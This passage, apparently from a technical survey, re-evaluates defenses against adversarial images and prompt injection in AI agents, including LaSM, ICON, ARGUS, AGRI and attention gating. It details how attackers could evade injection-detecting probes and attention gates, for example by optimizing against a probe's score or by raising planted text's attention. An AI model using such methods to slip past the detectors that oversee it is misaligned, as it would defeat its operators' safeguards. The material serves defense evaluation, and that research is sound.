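| What the defense does | Most effective attack | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Underlying model alone | Running time |
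|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer designed to settle into a stable state | Transfer from the underlying model | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Adds optimized offsets to activations (closed-loop control) | Stand-in gradient | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | Transfer, with stand-in gradients and averaging | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
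| Changes the image to raise confidence in the model's first answer | Queries only | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Changes the image until altered copies get matching predictions | Stand-in gradient averaged over the steps | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Changes the image in one step so that a second network rates it clean | Direct gradient | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Changes the image over ten steps to satisfy a detector of attacks | Stand-in gradient | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
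| Changes the image to restore structure found in natural images | Stand-in gradient with averaging | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | Direct gradient with averaging | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Several of the inflated claims came partly from a default setting in AutoAttack. Developers often ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and then tested the defended one on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever its attack fails, so if the underlying classifier is already fairly robust, most of the images in such a transfer test are clean. The first defense in the table had 60.9% accuracy on images transferred this way, but 52.2% when a similar attack returned its strongest attempt on every image, whether or not that attempt fooled the underlying classifier. Anyone who transfers planted instructions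 from one agent to another could make the same mistake by discarding those that narrowly failed on the first agent.

### Why the model underneath is the right comparison

The defense with 61.0% robust accuracy was built on a classifier that had 63.0% on its own, so adding the defense made the system slightly less robust and required 46 times the computation. Only a comparison with the original model can show whether an added component helps.

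Five of the nine defenses were built on classifiers that were already robust, mostly through adversarial training. Four of these ended up less robust than the underlying classifier, and one was unchanged. The other four defenses started from classifiers with accuracies between 0% and 7.7% under attack, and all of them raised that accuracy. The largest gain, from 0% to 33.7%, is not trivial, but it is well below what adversarial training achieves on its own, without the 176-fold increase in computation.

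The defense whose result was unchanged in the comparison adjusts the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first answer. This doesn't change the answer, so any image that fools the classifier also fools the defended system, apart from rare numerical errors. The defense does flatten the loss, which stops gradient attacks and attacks that rely on confidence scores. But an attack that uses only the final label, with 10,000 queries per image, reduced both the defended and undefended models to 66.6% accuracy.

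The underlying model also needs to be tested with a strong attack, or the comparison overstates its robustness. In one case, the classifier itself masked its gradients, and its accuracy was 65.4% against a 100-step attack but only 7.7% against better attacks.

A defense can make its underlying model more robust and still do worse than standard adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the detector-based purifier seemed to raise robust accuracy from 10.5% to 62.0% when Croce and colleagues used only transferred attacks. When they attacked the whole system directly, accuracy fell to 29.1%, and a longer attack lowered it to 25.0%. This is still more than double the original figure, but they note that standard adversarial training can produce a classifier with robust accuracy above 40%.

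The same comparison is easy to make for agent defenses, but evaluators have to adapt the attack separately to each version. Replaying injections written for the undefended agent would make the defense look stronger than it is, as the transferred images did here.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

The tenth defense, from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), combines predictions from many of a classifier's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on each intermediate layer of a 152-layer image network, then attacked the network's final answer. Most of the intermediate classifiers still recognized the original object, and only those on the last few layers predicted the attacker's label. Attacks on early layers likewise left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. If layers fail separately, an attacker should find it hard to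 change their combined prediction.

The defense has three parts:

1. It makes four versions of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and scales them all back to full size. It adds random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and color to each, and stacks them into one input with 12 channels instead of 3.
2. It runs the network on this stack and collects a prediction from the linear classifier on each layer.
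3. It combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

When layers' scores are simply averaged, an attacker can fool one layer so strongly that it outweighs the rest. CrossMax is designed to prevent this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid doesn't set the price. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across layers. Finally, it takes each class's median score across layers, or the k-th highest score when the layers differ in quality, and picks the class with the largest result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest score when combining layers.

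A small example with three layers and three classes shows the effect. The image shows a dog, and an attacker has fooled the third layer into seeing a ship:

| | Dog | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, raw scores | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 2, raw scores | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 3, raw scores | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain average | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Layer 1 after both subtractions | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 2 after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | −4 |
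| Layer 3 after both subtractions | −8 | −9 | 0 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The average gives "ship" and CrossMax gives "dog", so the rule does what its designers intended.

In the same example, the final score for "ship" comes entirely from layer 1. If the attacker raises layer 2's ship score by 0.5, no final score changes, but an increase of 1.5 makes layer 2 the source of the median instead. Small changes in layer 3 have no effect. The score for "dog" doesn't move either, because two layers rank it first and the subtraction fixes both of their entries at zero. A gradient attack at this point therefore gets very little information about two of the three layers, and whatever it learns goes out of date as soon as the ordering changes. k-Winners-Take-All, which also selected values by rank, created much the same difficulty.

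Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three complete copies of the defense, without adversarial training, and reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was about 5 points above the best model on the RobustBench ranking, which had 42.67%. They tested with the version of AutoAttack intended for randomized models, but nobody had designed an attack for CrossMax. The CIFAR-10 figure was measured on only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way.

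They gave two further reasons to trust the defense. Images optimized to fool the model often came to resemble the target class, as when a pear turned into two apples, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers look like noise. They also checked for gradient masking by replacing the final selection step with an average. This lowered the robust accuracy of a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that the drop would have been larger if the selection step had been masking gradients. But the averaged version kept the random noise and the two subtractions, which can also interfere with gradients. They also attacked each version separately, without testing whether images that fooled the averaged version would fool the original.

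### The re-evaluation and the reply

That transfer was central to the attack that followed. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) reported that the defense was not robust and that its randomness and its way of combining layers, CrossMax, both masked gradients. CrossMax makes the loss spiky because the layer that determines a score keeps changing.

The attackers used established techniques for both problems. They got around CrossMax by attacking a copy of the model that averages the layers' predictions. Every layer contributes to the gradient of an average, so attacking the copy pushes all the layers toward the wrong label together. If an image fools the copy, the wrong label has a good chance of winning the CrossMax vote too. They handled the noise by averaging gradients over many random draws. The first version of their paper reported that accuracy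 fell almost to zero.

That result was wrong, or at least much too strong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) and found that its images exceeded the permitted bound. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the changes in each to 8/255, but it measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255, more than half the brightness range. The attackers quickly acknowledged the error when Fort reported it in December 2024.

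They published a corrected version in February 2025. With the bound properly enforced, the results were still poor for the defense:

| | Before the adapted attack | After the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | about 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | about 14% |

Fort objects that the attackers tested a simplified version of the defense from a public demonstration notebook. He built a stronger version that uses all 54 layers with a classifier attached, attacked it within the bound, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He concludes that the defense has non-trivial robustness. That seems fair, since even the corrected attack left some accuracy and an undefended classifier would have almost none. But the original claim was that the defense beat the best adversarially trained model, and 20% is about half of that model's 42.67%. The figure also comes from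 the developer's own attack, so a better attack might reduce it.

He also questions what should count as a successful attack, because some of the altered images that fooled his model also seemed to fool people. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the model classified as a road and one of a sea that it classified as a mountain, and gave them a short list of labels to choose from. Most of the audience agreed with the model. If an attack makes a picture of a house look more like a road to people, the model's answer may not be a mistake. But two pictures and a short list of labels can't show how common this is. A similar problem arises in testing agents. When a user has asked an agent to follow the instructions in a document, the tester has to decide whether obeying text planted there was an error.

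Several of the people who introduced the bug were among the most experienced in the field, and they expected the defense to fail. Comparing every final input with the original, independently of the attack code, would have caught it. The equivalent check for an agent is to confirm that the attack changed only the text or images an outsider could control.

### Features that recur in agent defenses

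Like closed-loop control and the layer vote, the agent defenses act at particular depths in the network. LaSM scales layers 7 to 18 of its main 28-layer model, and CounterSteer edits layers 12, 16 and 20 of one of its models. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) steers layers 8 to 18 in models that read images, video or audio. The developers chose these layers by experiment, on the models and attacks they had. The layer vote shows that such experiments can mislead, because its layers failed separately when each attack targeted one of them but tended much more to fail together when an attack targeted all of them.

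ARGUS also has a trigger that it computes from the input. While the model produces its first token, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) decides in the early layers whether the input contains an injected instruction. If the probe finds none, the model runs normally. If it finds one, ARGUS steers every token of the answer. It uses a fixed strength for the first token and then calculates the strength from the activation a:

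strength = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

The terms w and b are the weights and bias of another probe, which separates following the user from following the injection, and τ is a safety margin. The strength is zero when the activation is already far enough on the user's side. A final probe checks whether the model is still following the injection. If it is, the defense replaces the answer with a refusal.

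These hard thresholds can mask gradients, as the image defenses did. Also, the original, unsteered model processes any input that stays just below the detection threshold. An attacker with the weights can optimize against the probe's continuous score instead of its yes-or-no decision. Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker without the weights, so their results don't cover this case.

LaSM and CounterSteer have no such trigger. LaSM multiplies weights by a constant, which gives another fixed model, and CounterSteer subtracts a fixed direction, which is a smooth operation, so neither should hide gradients as CrossMax does. This makes them easier to test in this respect, though Russinovich points out that the fixed strength of CounterSteer's edit still determines how sensitive it is, and that some blandly worded injections act below that level. He also looked at how three trigger-based defenses,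 including ARGUS and ICON, had been tested, and found no reported results on agent tasks against an attacker who knew about the defense.

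## Layer scaling and steering triggered by a detector

Some internal-modulation defenses change the model in the same way for every input, while others change it only when a detector flags a problem. Using a detector limits the damage to performance on ordinary tasks, but attackers can target the detector too. A test of such a defense should establish what triggers the change, whether the attacker can influence the trigger, and whether gradients pass through it. LaSM, ICON and ARGUS compare as follows.

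| Defense | What sets off the change | Can the attacker influence the trigger? | Do gradients pass through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaSM | Nothing; it scales the same layers for every input | There is no trigger | Yes, as in any ordinary model |
| ICON | A small neural network that finds the model's attention abnormally concentrated | Yes, because planted text affects where attention goes | Through the detector's score, but not through its yes-or-no decision |
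| ARGUS | A linear probe that finds an injected instruction in an early layer | Yes, because a planted image, clip or sound affects the activations | Through the probe's score, but not through its yes-or-no decision |

The last column shows whether a standard gradient attack is a fair test of each defense or needs adjusting first. It does not rank the defenses by robustness.

### LaSM: scaling the middle layers

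LaSM protects screen-operating agents from pop-ups. Its update rule multiplies what each block adds to the residual stream by a factor α:

X′ = X + α · Attention(Norm(X))

X_next = X′ + α · MLP(Norm(X′))

Yan and colleagues set α to 1.1 in layers 7 to 18 of Qwen2-VL-7B, a 28-layer model that reads images and text, and left the other layers unchanged.

In practice, they multiply every projection matrix in those layers by α, which changes more than the equations suggest. With α = 1.1, the change is considerably larger than 10%. An attention block has four such matrices, which produce the queries, the keys, the values and the block's output. Scaling both the queries and the keys multiplies the attention scores by 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.21, ignoring the bias terms that some models add. The value and output matrices multiply the block's contribution by another 1.21. In the MLP block, three matrices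 act on the most active neurons, whose contribution grows by roughly a third.

Larger scores also make attention sharper. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and one scores 2 points higher than the other. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Scaling widens the gap to 2.42 points and changes the weights to 0.92 and 0.08. The higher-scoring token gains weight whether it belongs to the pop-up's close button or to the attacker's text. LaSM has no information about which parts of the screen to trust, so it can help only if the model already favors the right tokens in those layers.

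Yan and colleagues found the layers by trial. They first compared attention patterns behind right and wrong answers and saw the clearest differences in layers 21 to 26, but scaling those layers made the agent worse at handling pop-ups. They then scaled all 28 layers and narrowed the range from each end in turn, keeping the range that gave the most correct answers. With layers 7 to 18 scaled, the model paid more attention to the close button, and they concluded that the middle layers are central to safety-related reasoning. They arrived at this explanation after the search had picked the layers, though it may be true. The best score in the search also appears to be the main result reported below, which would mean they chose the settings partly by using the test images.

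### How well LaSM worked

A defense succeeds in these tests only if the agent closes the pop-up. On an existing set of pop-up screenshots, LaSM raised the success rate of Qwen2-VL-7B from 8.05% to 84.80%. Scaling only the attention weights gave a rate of 0.95%, and scaling only the MLP weights gave 0.47%, both worse than no defense. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two blocks have to change together, because scaling one alone upsets the balance between them. This result makes it harder to attribute the improvement simply to sharper attention on the right button, since scaling the attention weights alone would also sharpen attention.

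The improvement varied widely between models, each with its own layers and factor:

| Model | Layers scaled | Factor | Success without LaSM | Success with LaSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 15–21 | 1.1 | 13.27% | 85.31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7–18 | 1.1 | 8.05% | 84.80% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 12–28 | 1.15 | 2.84% | 45.42% |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 17–21 | 1.15 | 1.9% | 34.6% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 15–25 | 1.05 | 15.17% | 29.86% |
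| Qwen2-VL-2B | 8–18 | 1.1 | 0.94% | 23.20% |

Success also depends on the scaling factor. In a separate comparison on Qwen2-VL-7B, it was 1.42% with no scaling, 29.38% at a factor of 1.05, 94.79% at 1.10, 82.46% at 1.15 and 16.11% at 1.30. The rate without scaling differs from the 8.05% above, so these figures are comparable only with one another. The peak is narrow, which could mean that the settings suit these particular pop-ups rather than making the model better at ignoring planted content in general.

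A larger test used 12 pop-up styles on 200 screenshots, for 2,400 images in all. The styles varied in size, color and whether the text related to the user's request. On Qwen2-VL-7B, LaSM raised average success from 18.9% to 66.4% for unrelated text and from 14.8% to 68.3% for related text. On LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, it raised average success from 68.6% to 81.2% for unrelated text and from 60.8% to 78.0% for related text. According to the paper's introduction, success is above 95% for every style, but in the results table LaSM alone never exceeds 72.9% on Qwen2-VL-7B.

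A one-line prompt did better on the same model. When Yan and colleagues told the agent to try closing the page if nothing on it was useful, success without LaSM was 96.3% for unrelated text and 92.7% for related text. Adding LaSM raised these figures to 100.0% and 99.8%. They point out that every image in this test contained a pop-up, which favors a prompt that tells the agent to try closing the page.

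Complete tasks were harder than single screenshots. Yan and colleagues inserted one pop-up into each of 224 phone tasks that OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could finish without error. LaSM raised task success from 18.75% to 30.36% when the pop-up was at the top of the screen. The model closed 41.9% of pop-ups at the top of the screen and 59.37% at the bottom, compared with 85.31% in single screenshots.

The scaling also caused failures elsewhere in the tasks, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Without LaSM, the agent closed about 44 of the 224 pop-ups at the top of the screen and finished 42 tasks. With LaSM, it closed about 94 and finished only 68. They also report that the agent often fails when the screen behind the pop-up is nearly blank or when the agent is in the middle of typing.

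### Fixed scaling produces another fixed model

LaSM only rescales stored weights, so an operator could save the scaled version of Qwen2-VL-7B and run it like any other model. An attacker who had read the published settings could do the same, then run ordinary gradient attacks directly on the scaled model.

These tests used pop-ups that the original Qwen2-VL-7B usually failed to close. The scaled model may have done better because it has fewer weaknesses, or because it has different ones that nobody has looked for. To find out which, a tester would have to design pop-ups that target the scaled model.

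Yan and colleagues tested pop-ups with fixed styles and positions, and neither the paper nor its appendices include an attack that adapts to the defense. The most important missing test would let an attacker adjust the pop-up's wording, layout and pixels against the scaled model, then do the same against the original model with the same effort. If both models were equally easy to fool, the scaling would protect the agent only from pop-ups designed without it in mind.

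### ICON: detecting concentrated attention

ICON relies on a difference that Wang and colleagues observed between hijacked and ordinary agents. When an injection succeeds, some attention heads concentrate on a few planted tokens. When an agent is doing its job, it tends to draw on more of the record. Their Focus Intensity Score measures this concentration. For a head reading N tokens, with a_ij as the weight that generated token i gives to token j,

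E_i = −(1 / log N) · Σⱼ a_ij log a_ij

score = 1 − average of E_i over the generated tokens

E_i measures how spread out the attention weights are. It is their entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 of 1,000 tokens, E_i is log 100 / log 1,000, or 0.67, and the score is 0.33. If it attends equally to just 2 tokens, E_i is 0.10 and the score is 0.90.

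The score doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention. A head that spreads its attention over 100 planted tokens gets the same 0.33 as one that spreads it over 100 tokens of the user's request. ICON can therefore detect successful injections only if they produce concentrated attention, as they did in its training data. The detector's usefulness depends largely on whether an attacker could hijack an agent without producing concentrated attention, which is still an open question.

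Wang and colleagues use the score to choose a few sensitive layers. For each head in those layers, the detector records the minimum, average and standard deviation of E_i over the generated tokens. Four layers of 32 heads give 384 numbers, which a neural network with 31,553 parameters classifies as normal or attacked. Training on 255 examples took less than two minutes. The average and standard deviation cover the whole output, so the model must write its proposed action before the detector can check it. This is acceptable for an agent if the surrounding software holds back the tool call until the check finishes.

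A language model revised each training attack so that the agent's internal state looked more like normal operation while the agent still called the wrong tool. This probably improved the detector, but it was not an adaptive test of ICON because the attacks were revised before the detector existed.

### How ICON suppresses attention

When the detector fires, ICON reduces the strongest attention weights in the heads it flags as abnormal. The scope setting determines what share of tokens it suppresses in each head, starting with those that receive the most attention, and the intensity setting is the factor below 1 by which it multiplies their weights. The softmax then redistributes the freed attention among the remaining tokens.

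Suppose the scope is 1% and an attention head attends to 1,000 tokens, so ICON suppresses ten of them. If those ten held 80% of the attention and ICON cuts their contribution tenfold before the softmax normalizes, their share falls to about 29%, and the share of all the other tokens rises from 20% to about 71%. ICON selects tokens by the attention they receive, not by their source, so the ten suppressed tokens may include part of the user's request, and the others may include the rest of a long planted instruction.

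A tester would need to know exactly where the change happens, because the defense would behave differently if it were applied before the softmax rather than after. Wang and colleagues say the change happens before the softmax, but their formula multiplies attention weights, which normally exist only after it. Russinovich left ICON out of a comparison of defenses because its developers had released no code.

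### How well ICON worked

The main comparison averages three kinds of attack. For Qwen-3-8B, which completed 69.8% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, the results were:

| Defense | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 43.1% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 21.8% | 48.9% |
| Repeating the instructions in the prompt | 16.8% | 51.0% |
| MELON, a filter on tool calls | 3.2% | 43.7% |
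| Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| ICON | 0.4% | 53.8% |

ICON nearly matched Qwen3Guard's ASR and let the agent finish more of its work, recovering about 40% of the utility lost to the attacks. The paper's text puts the next-best defense's utility below 49%, but repeating the instructions gave 51.0%, so ICON's lead in utility is under 3 points. Its main advantage over repeating the instructions is in security. ICON's average ASR was 0.3% on both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-8B, down from 35.7% and 30.9%. On three models that read images, it lowered the average from 59.0% to 2.9%.

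The detector was trained on data from TrojanTools, one of the three attacks in the main comparison, so its results on unseen benchmarks are more informative. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions, it caught 98.0% of attacks on Qwen-3-8B and 97.3% on LLaMA-3.1-8B. On InjecAgent, it caught 80.1% and 85.4%. About one in five InjecAgent attacks on Qwen-3-8B went undetected and so did not trigger the defense. Some of those would have failed anyway, but Wang and colleagues do not report attack success rates for these benchmarks. They also do not report how often the detector interrupts harmless tasks, which an operator would need to know before leaving it on.

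The attacker in these tests had no access to the model's internals and did not adapt to ICON. The most important missing test would search for injections that cause the wrong tool call while keeping the detector's score low. It would have to run against the whole system, including the suppression step, because an attack could succeed either by avoiding the detector or by surviving the suppression.

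### ARGUS: steering toward the user's instruction

ARGUS protects models that take images, video or audio. To find a steering direction, Lu and colleagues built pairs of examples with the same question, file and injected instruction. One example in each pair ended with the right answer to the user's question, and the other with the answer the attacker wanted. A linear probe on the last token's activation distinguished the two with nearly 100% accuracy in most layers.

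A direction that separates two behaviors doesn't necessarily control them. Russinovich found one that cleanly separated attacks in new examples, but attack success stayed at about 30% with or without steering along it. Lu and colleagues checked for this by steering both ways, and the models followed the user more when activations were pushed toward the user's side and the attacker more when they were pushed the other way. This is good evidence that their direction affects behavior, at least for the kind of instructions they used.

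ARGUS also reports that several directions at right angles to one another could separate the two behaviors. In every medium, at least two of the three probes tested were more than 95% accurate. ARGUS combines such directions, choosing the mixture that makes the correct answer to the user's question most likely. Having several directions helps the developers avoid ones that damage the model's normal abilities. It may also help attackers, because steering along one mixture leaves activations free to vary along the others.

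At run time, the detection probe reads layer 6 for images and video, and layer 8 for audio. The steering and the final check run only if this linear probe fires, so an attacker who evades it defeats all three stages.

If the probe fires, ARGUS steers layer 13 for images, layers 12 to 15 for video, and layers 13, 15 and 16 for audio. After the first token, it uses only the strength required to move the activation's score out of the attacker's side and up to a safety margin. Suppose another probe's weights have a squared length of 4, an activation scores 3 on the attacker's side, and the safety margin is 1. The required strength is (3 + 1) / 4 = 1, which moves the score from 3 to −1.

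Any activation with a score above −1 also ends up at exactly −1. The gradient along that direction is correctly zero, because changes along it no longer affect the steered activation. Gradients still pass along every other direction. A tester could get around the detection probe's yes-or-no decision by letting ARGUS choose its steering, then holding that steering fixed while computing the gradient, as Croce and colleagues did with closed-loop control.

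### How well ARGUS worked

Lu and colleagues tested 1,000 examples for each medium. They measured how often the model carried out the attacker's instruction correctly and how often it still answered the user's question.

| | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's instruction carried out, no defense | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| With ARGUS but no final check | 4.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| With full ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
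| User's question answered under attack, no defense | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| With full ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |

Steering prevented most of the attacks, and the final check replaced nearly all the remaining bad answers with refusals. ARGUS added 3 to 6 milliseconds per example and left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. Adversarial training reduced successful attacks to between 1.4% and 2.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 49.6% to 40.7%. On three other models, reported in the appendices, ARGUS held successful attacks to 0.2% or less.

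Clean accuracy did not change because the detection probe classified every test example correctly, but the test was narrow. Every test attack used the same opening sentence, followed by a request to print a random string. The probe did cope with new wording, since the training attacks used 442 different openings and made other requests. But Lu and colleagues inserted every attack in the same way within each medium: a block of black text on white beside an image, a three-second clip of text in a video, or synthetic speech in a recording. They inserted nothing into the clean examples.

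The probe could have reached 100% by detecting that text had been inserted, rather than that the text was an instruction. A test with harmless text inserted in the same way would have distinguished these possibilities and shown how ARGUS treats ordinary screenshots full of text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a case study in which differences in length, position or appearance could explain another injection probe's high score.

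The tested attacker had no access to the weights and used one fixed template, on question-answering tasks with no tool calls. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attack adapted to ARGUS. The most important missing test would use an image optimized both to score low on the detection probe and to make the model obey the planted instruction. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so the gradient methods that broke the image classifiers would apply almost directly. A second test should measure actions, because an agent can make a harmful tool call without printing any particular string.

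### What attackers have done to similar detectors

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B caught every plain injection at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless inputs. The attacker then used gradients to find added text that lowered the probe's score while the model still obeyed the injection. The probe's detection rate fell to 47.5%. The detection rate of a separate text classifier, which the attacker had not targeted, fell only from 62.5% to 60.0%.

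This suggests that adding a second, unrelated detector would make an attack harder, although an attacker who knew about both could target them together. The result doesn't apply directly to ICON or ARGUS, which read different signals and try to correct the model after detection. But the probe's near-perfect accuracy on ordinary attacks did not predict how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

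*BASIS* (2026), a defense built on attention probes, shows how the missing experiment could be done. Its developers attacked it with a gradient method and a gradient-free search. Both methods optimized injections to make the model produce the attacker's text while keeping the probe's score low. Both goals are necessary because an injection that evades the detector but has no effect on the agent is not a successful attack.

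Detectors also differ in which attacks they catch. Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on two models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a method that tracks attention moving away from the user's instruction scored 0.949 on attacks that succeeded and 0.691 on attacks that failed. A probe trained to recognize whether an injection was present scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on failed ones. The same pattern appeared on Gemma-4-26B.

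An overall detection rate can therefore look good because the detector catches attacks that the model would have ignored anyway. This supports some optimism about ICON, which uses attention to detect attacks, and some caution about ARGUS, whose detection probe learned to recognize the presence of an injection. The evidence is indirect because Gupta and Tembey tested neither defense. Their attention method measures whether attention moves away from the user's instruction, not how concentrated it is. Their attackers also never saw the detectors' scores.

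No one outside the original teams appears to have published a re-evaluation of LaSM, ICON or ARGUS. Russinovich came closest when he compared defenses with CounterSteer. He did not include ICON. He adapted ARGUS's rule for setting steering strength to his text-based tests but got no valid measurement, because its developers had evaluated it only on media other than text.

Russinovich tested AGRI, another defense triggered by a probe. When the probe fires, AGRI inserts text at the start of the model's reasoning instead of changing attention or activations. He ran his own version against an attacker that used the defended agent's responses to rewrite injections over six rounds. The attacker succeeded in 14.3% of cases on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 67.3% without a defense, and in 41.1% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 73.0%. Most of the successes on Qwen3-30B came from the attacker's starting injections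 rather than from the rewriting.

AGRI's probe often fired and the defense inserted its text, but the model carried out the attack anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite similar results from AGRI's developers, who studied 634 cases in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. A test of ICON or ARGUS should therefore record separately whether the detector fired and whether the attack succeeded, to show whether the defense needs a better trigger or a stronger correction.

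## Attention gates set by the source of the text

Unlike ICON and ARGUS, Heads of Security has no detector for an attacker to target. The software around the model already tracks which text came from the user and which came from a tool, so it labels every token by source. Each attention head then scales its attention to text with each label by its own learned factor, called an attention gate. Shilov and colleagues published the method in October 2026, and no outside team appears to have re-tested it yet.

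### From emphasizing instructions to gating untrusted text

The idea grew out of attempts to make models follow instructions more reliably. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt as important. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked text by 0.01, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues applied this change to each head separately on samples from several tasks and kept the heads that helped across tasks. On LLaMA-7B, PASTA worked best when applied to 50 to 100 heads rather than all of them.

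InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head, rather than only in selected heads. This multiplies their exponentiated scores by e^B. PASTA's factor of 0.01 is equivalent to adding ln 0.01, or about −4.6, to the scores of all tokens outside the instruction. *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that both methods can only strengthen an instruction.

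Hung, Ko and colleagues reported in *Attention Tracker* that certain heads shift their focus to an injected instruction. This gave a reason to treat heads separately, since a defense could restrict those heads and still let the others attend to the document.

### How the gates work

Heads of Security puts every token in one of three channels. The trusted channel holds the system prompt, the user's request and the model's own output, and the untrusted channel holds tool outputs. The template channel holds the chat format's markers, including the input's first token, which usually receives a lot of attention regardless of the text's content.

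Each head has a table of nine numbers, one for every pairing of a reading channel with a channel it reads from. When a token in channel c looks at token j in channel cⱼ, the head computes

scoreⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d + log σ(g[c, cⱼ])

a = softmax(score)

Here g is the entry in the table, and the gate is σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), which lies between 0 and 1. Adding the gate's logarithm to a score multiplies the exponentiated score by the gate. A gate near 1 has almost no effect, and a gate near 0 nearly removes the token from the head's attention.

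Only differences between gates affect attention, because the softmax divides by the total. A head can therefore learn to attend more to untrusted text by lowering its gate on trusted text further than its gate on untrusted text. Training starts with every g at 1, which makes every gate 0.73, so the defended model initially behaves exactly like the original.

Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads with nine gates each, for a total of 46,080 trained numbers. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight reasoning model, has 24 layers of 64 heads. Each head has a built-in sink that can absorb attention without adding anything to the output. Gating the sink as well brings the count to 12 numbers per head, or 18,432 for the whole model.

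### Training on preferred and rejected answers

The gates learn from the same kind of data as SecAlign, a fine-tuning defense that serves as the main comparison. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe the current recipe. Each training input x contains a user's instruction, some data, and a second instruction planted in the data. The preferred answer y⁺ is an answer to the user's instruction, and the rejected answer y⁻ is an answer to the planted one. Training minimizes

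loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. SecAlign trains 349 million added parameters on Llama-3.3-70B to achieve this, while Heads of Security changes only the gates.

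The position of planted instructions in the training data can matter a great deal. An earlier version of SecAlign always put them at the end, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

### Each gate is a finite handicap

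Gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text make a tenfold cut, which reduces a planted instruction's share from 50% to about 9% if the head scores it equally with the user's request. In general, if r is the ratio of the untrusted gate to the trusted one and Δ is the amount by which the attacker raises the planted text's score, then

planted text's share = r·e^Δ / (1 + r·e^Δ)

With r at 0.1, raising the score by 1 increases the share to 21%, and raising it by ln 10, about 2.3, restores the original 50%. A gate of 0.01 would double the required increase to 4.6. Because the sigmoid never reaches zero, no gate closes completely, and the increase an attacker needs, ln(1/r), is always finite. Completely closing the untrusted gates in every head would remove this weakness, but the model could then no longer read the email it had to summarize.

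The calculation treats each text as a single token. Attention adds up over tokens, so ten times as many planted tokens with the same score would also cancel a gate of 0.1. Guardieiro and colleagues proved a similar limit for an idealized model in which instructions and other text act as competing rules. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply, a bias of B multiplies the strength that the competing text needs by roughly

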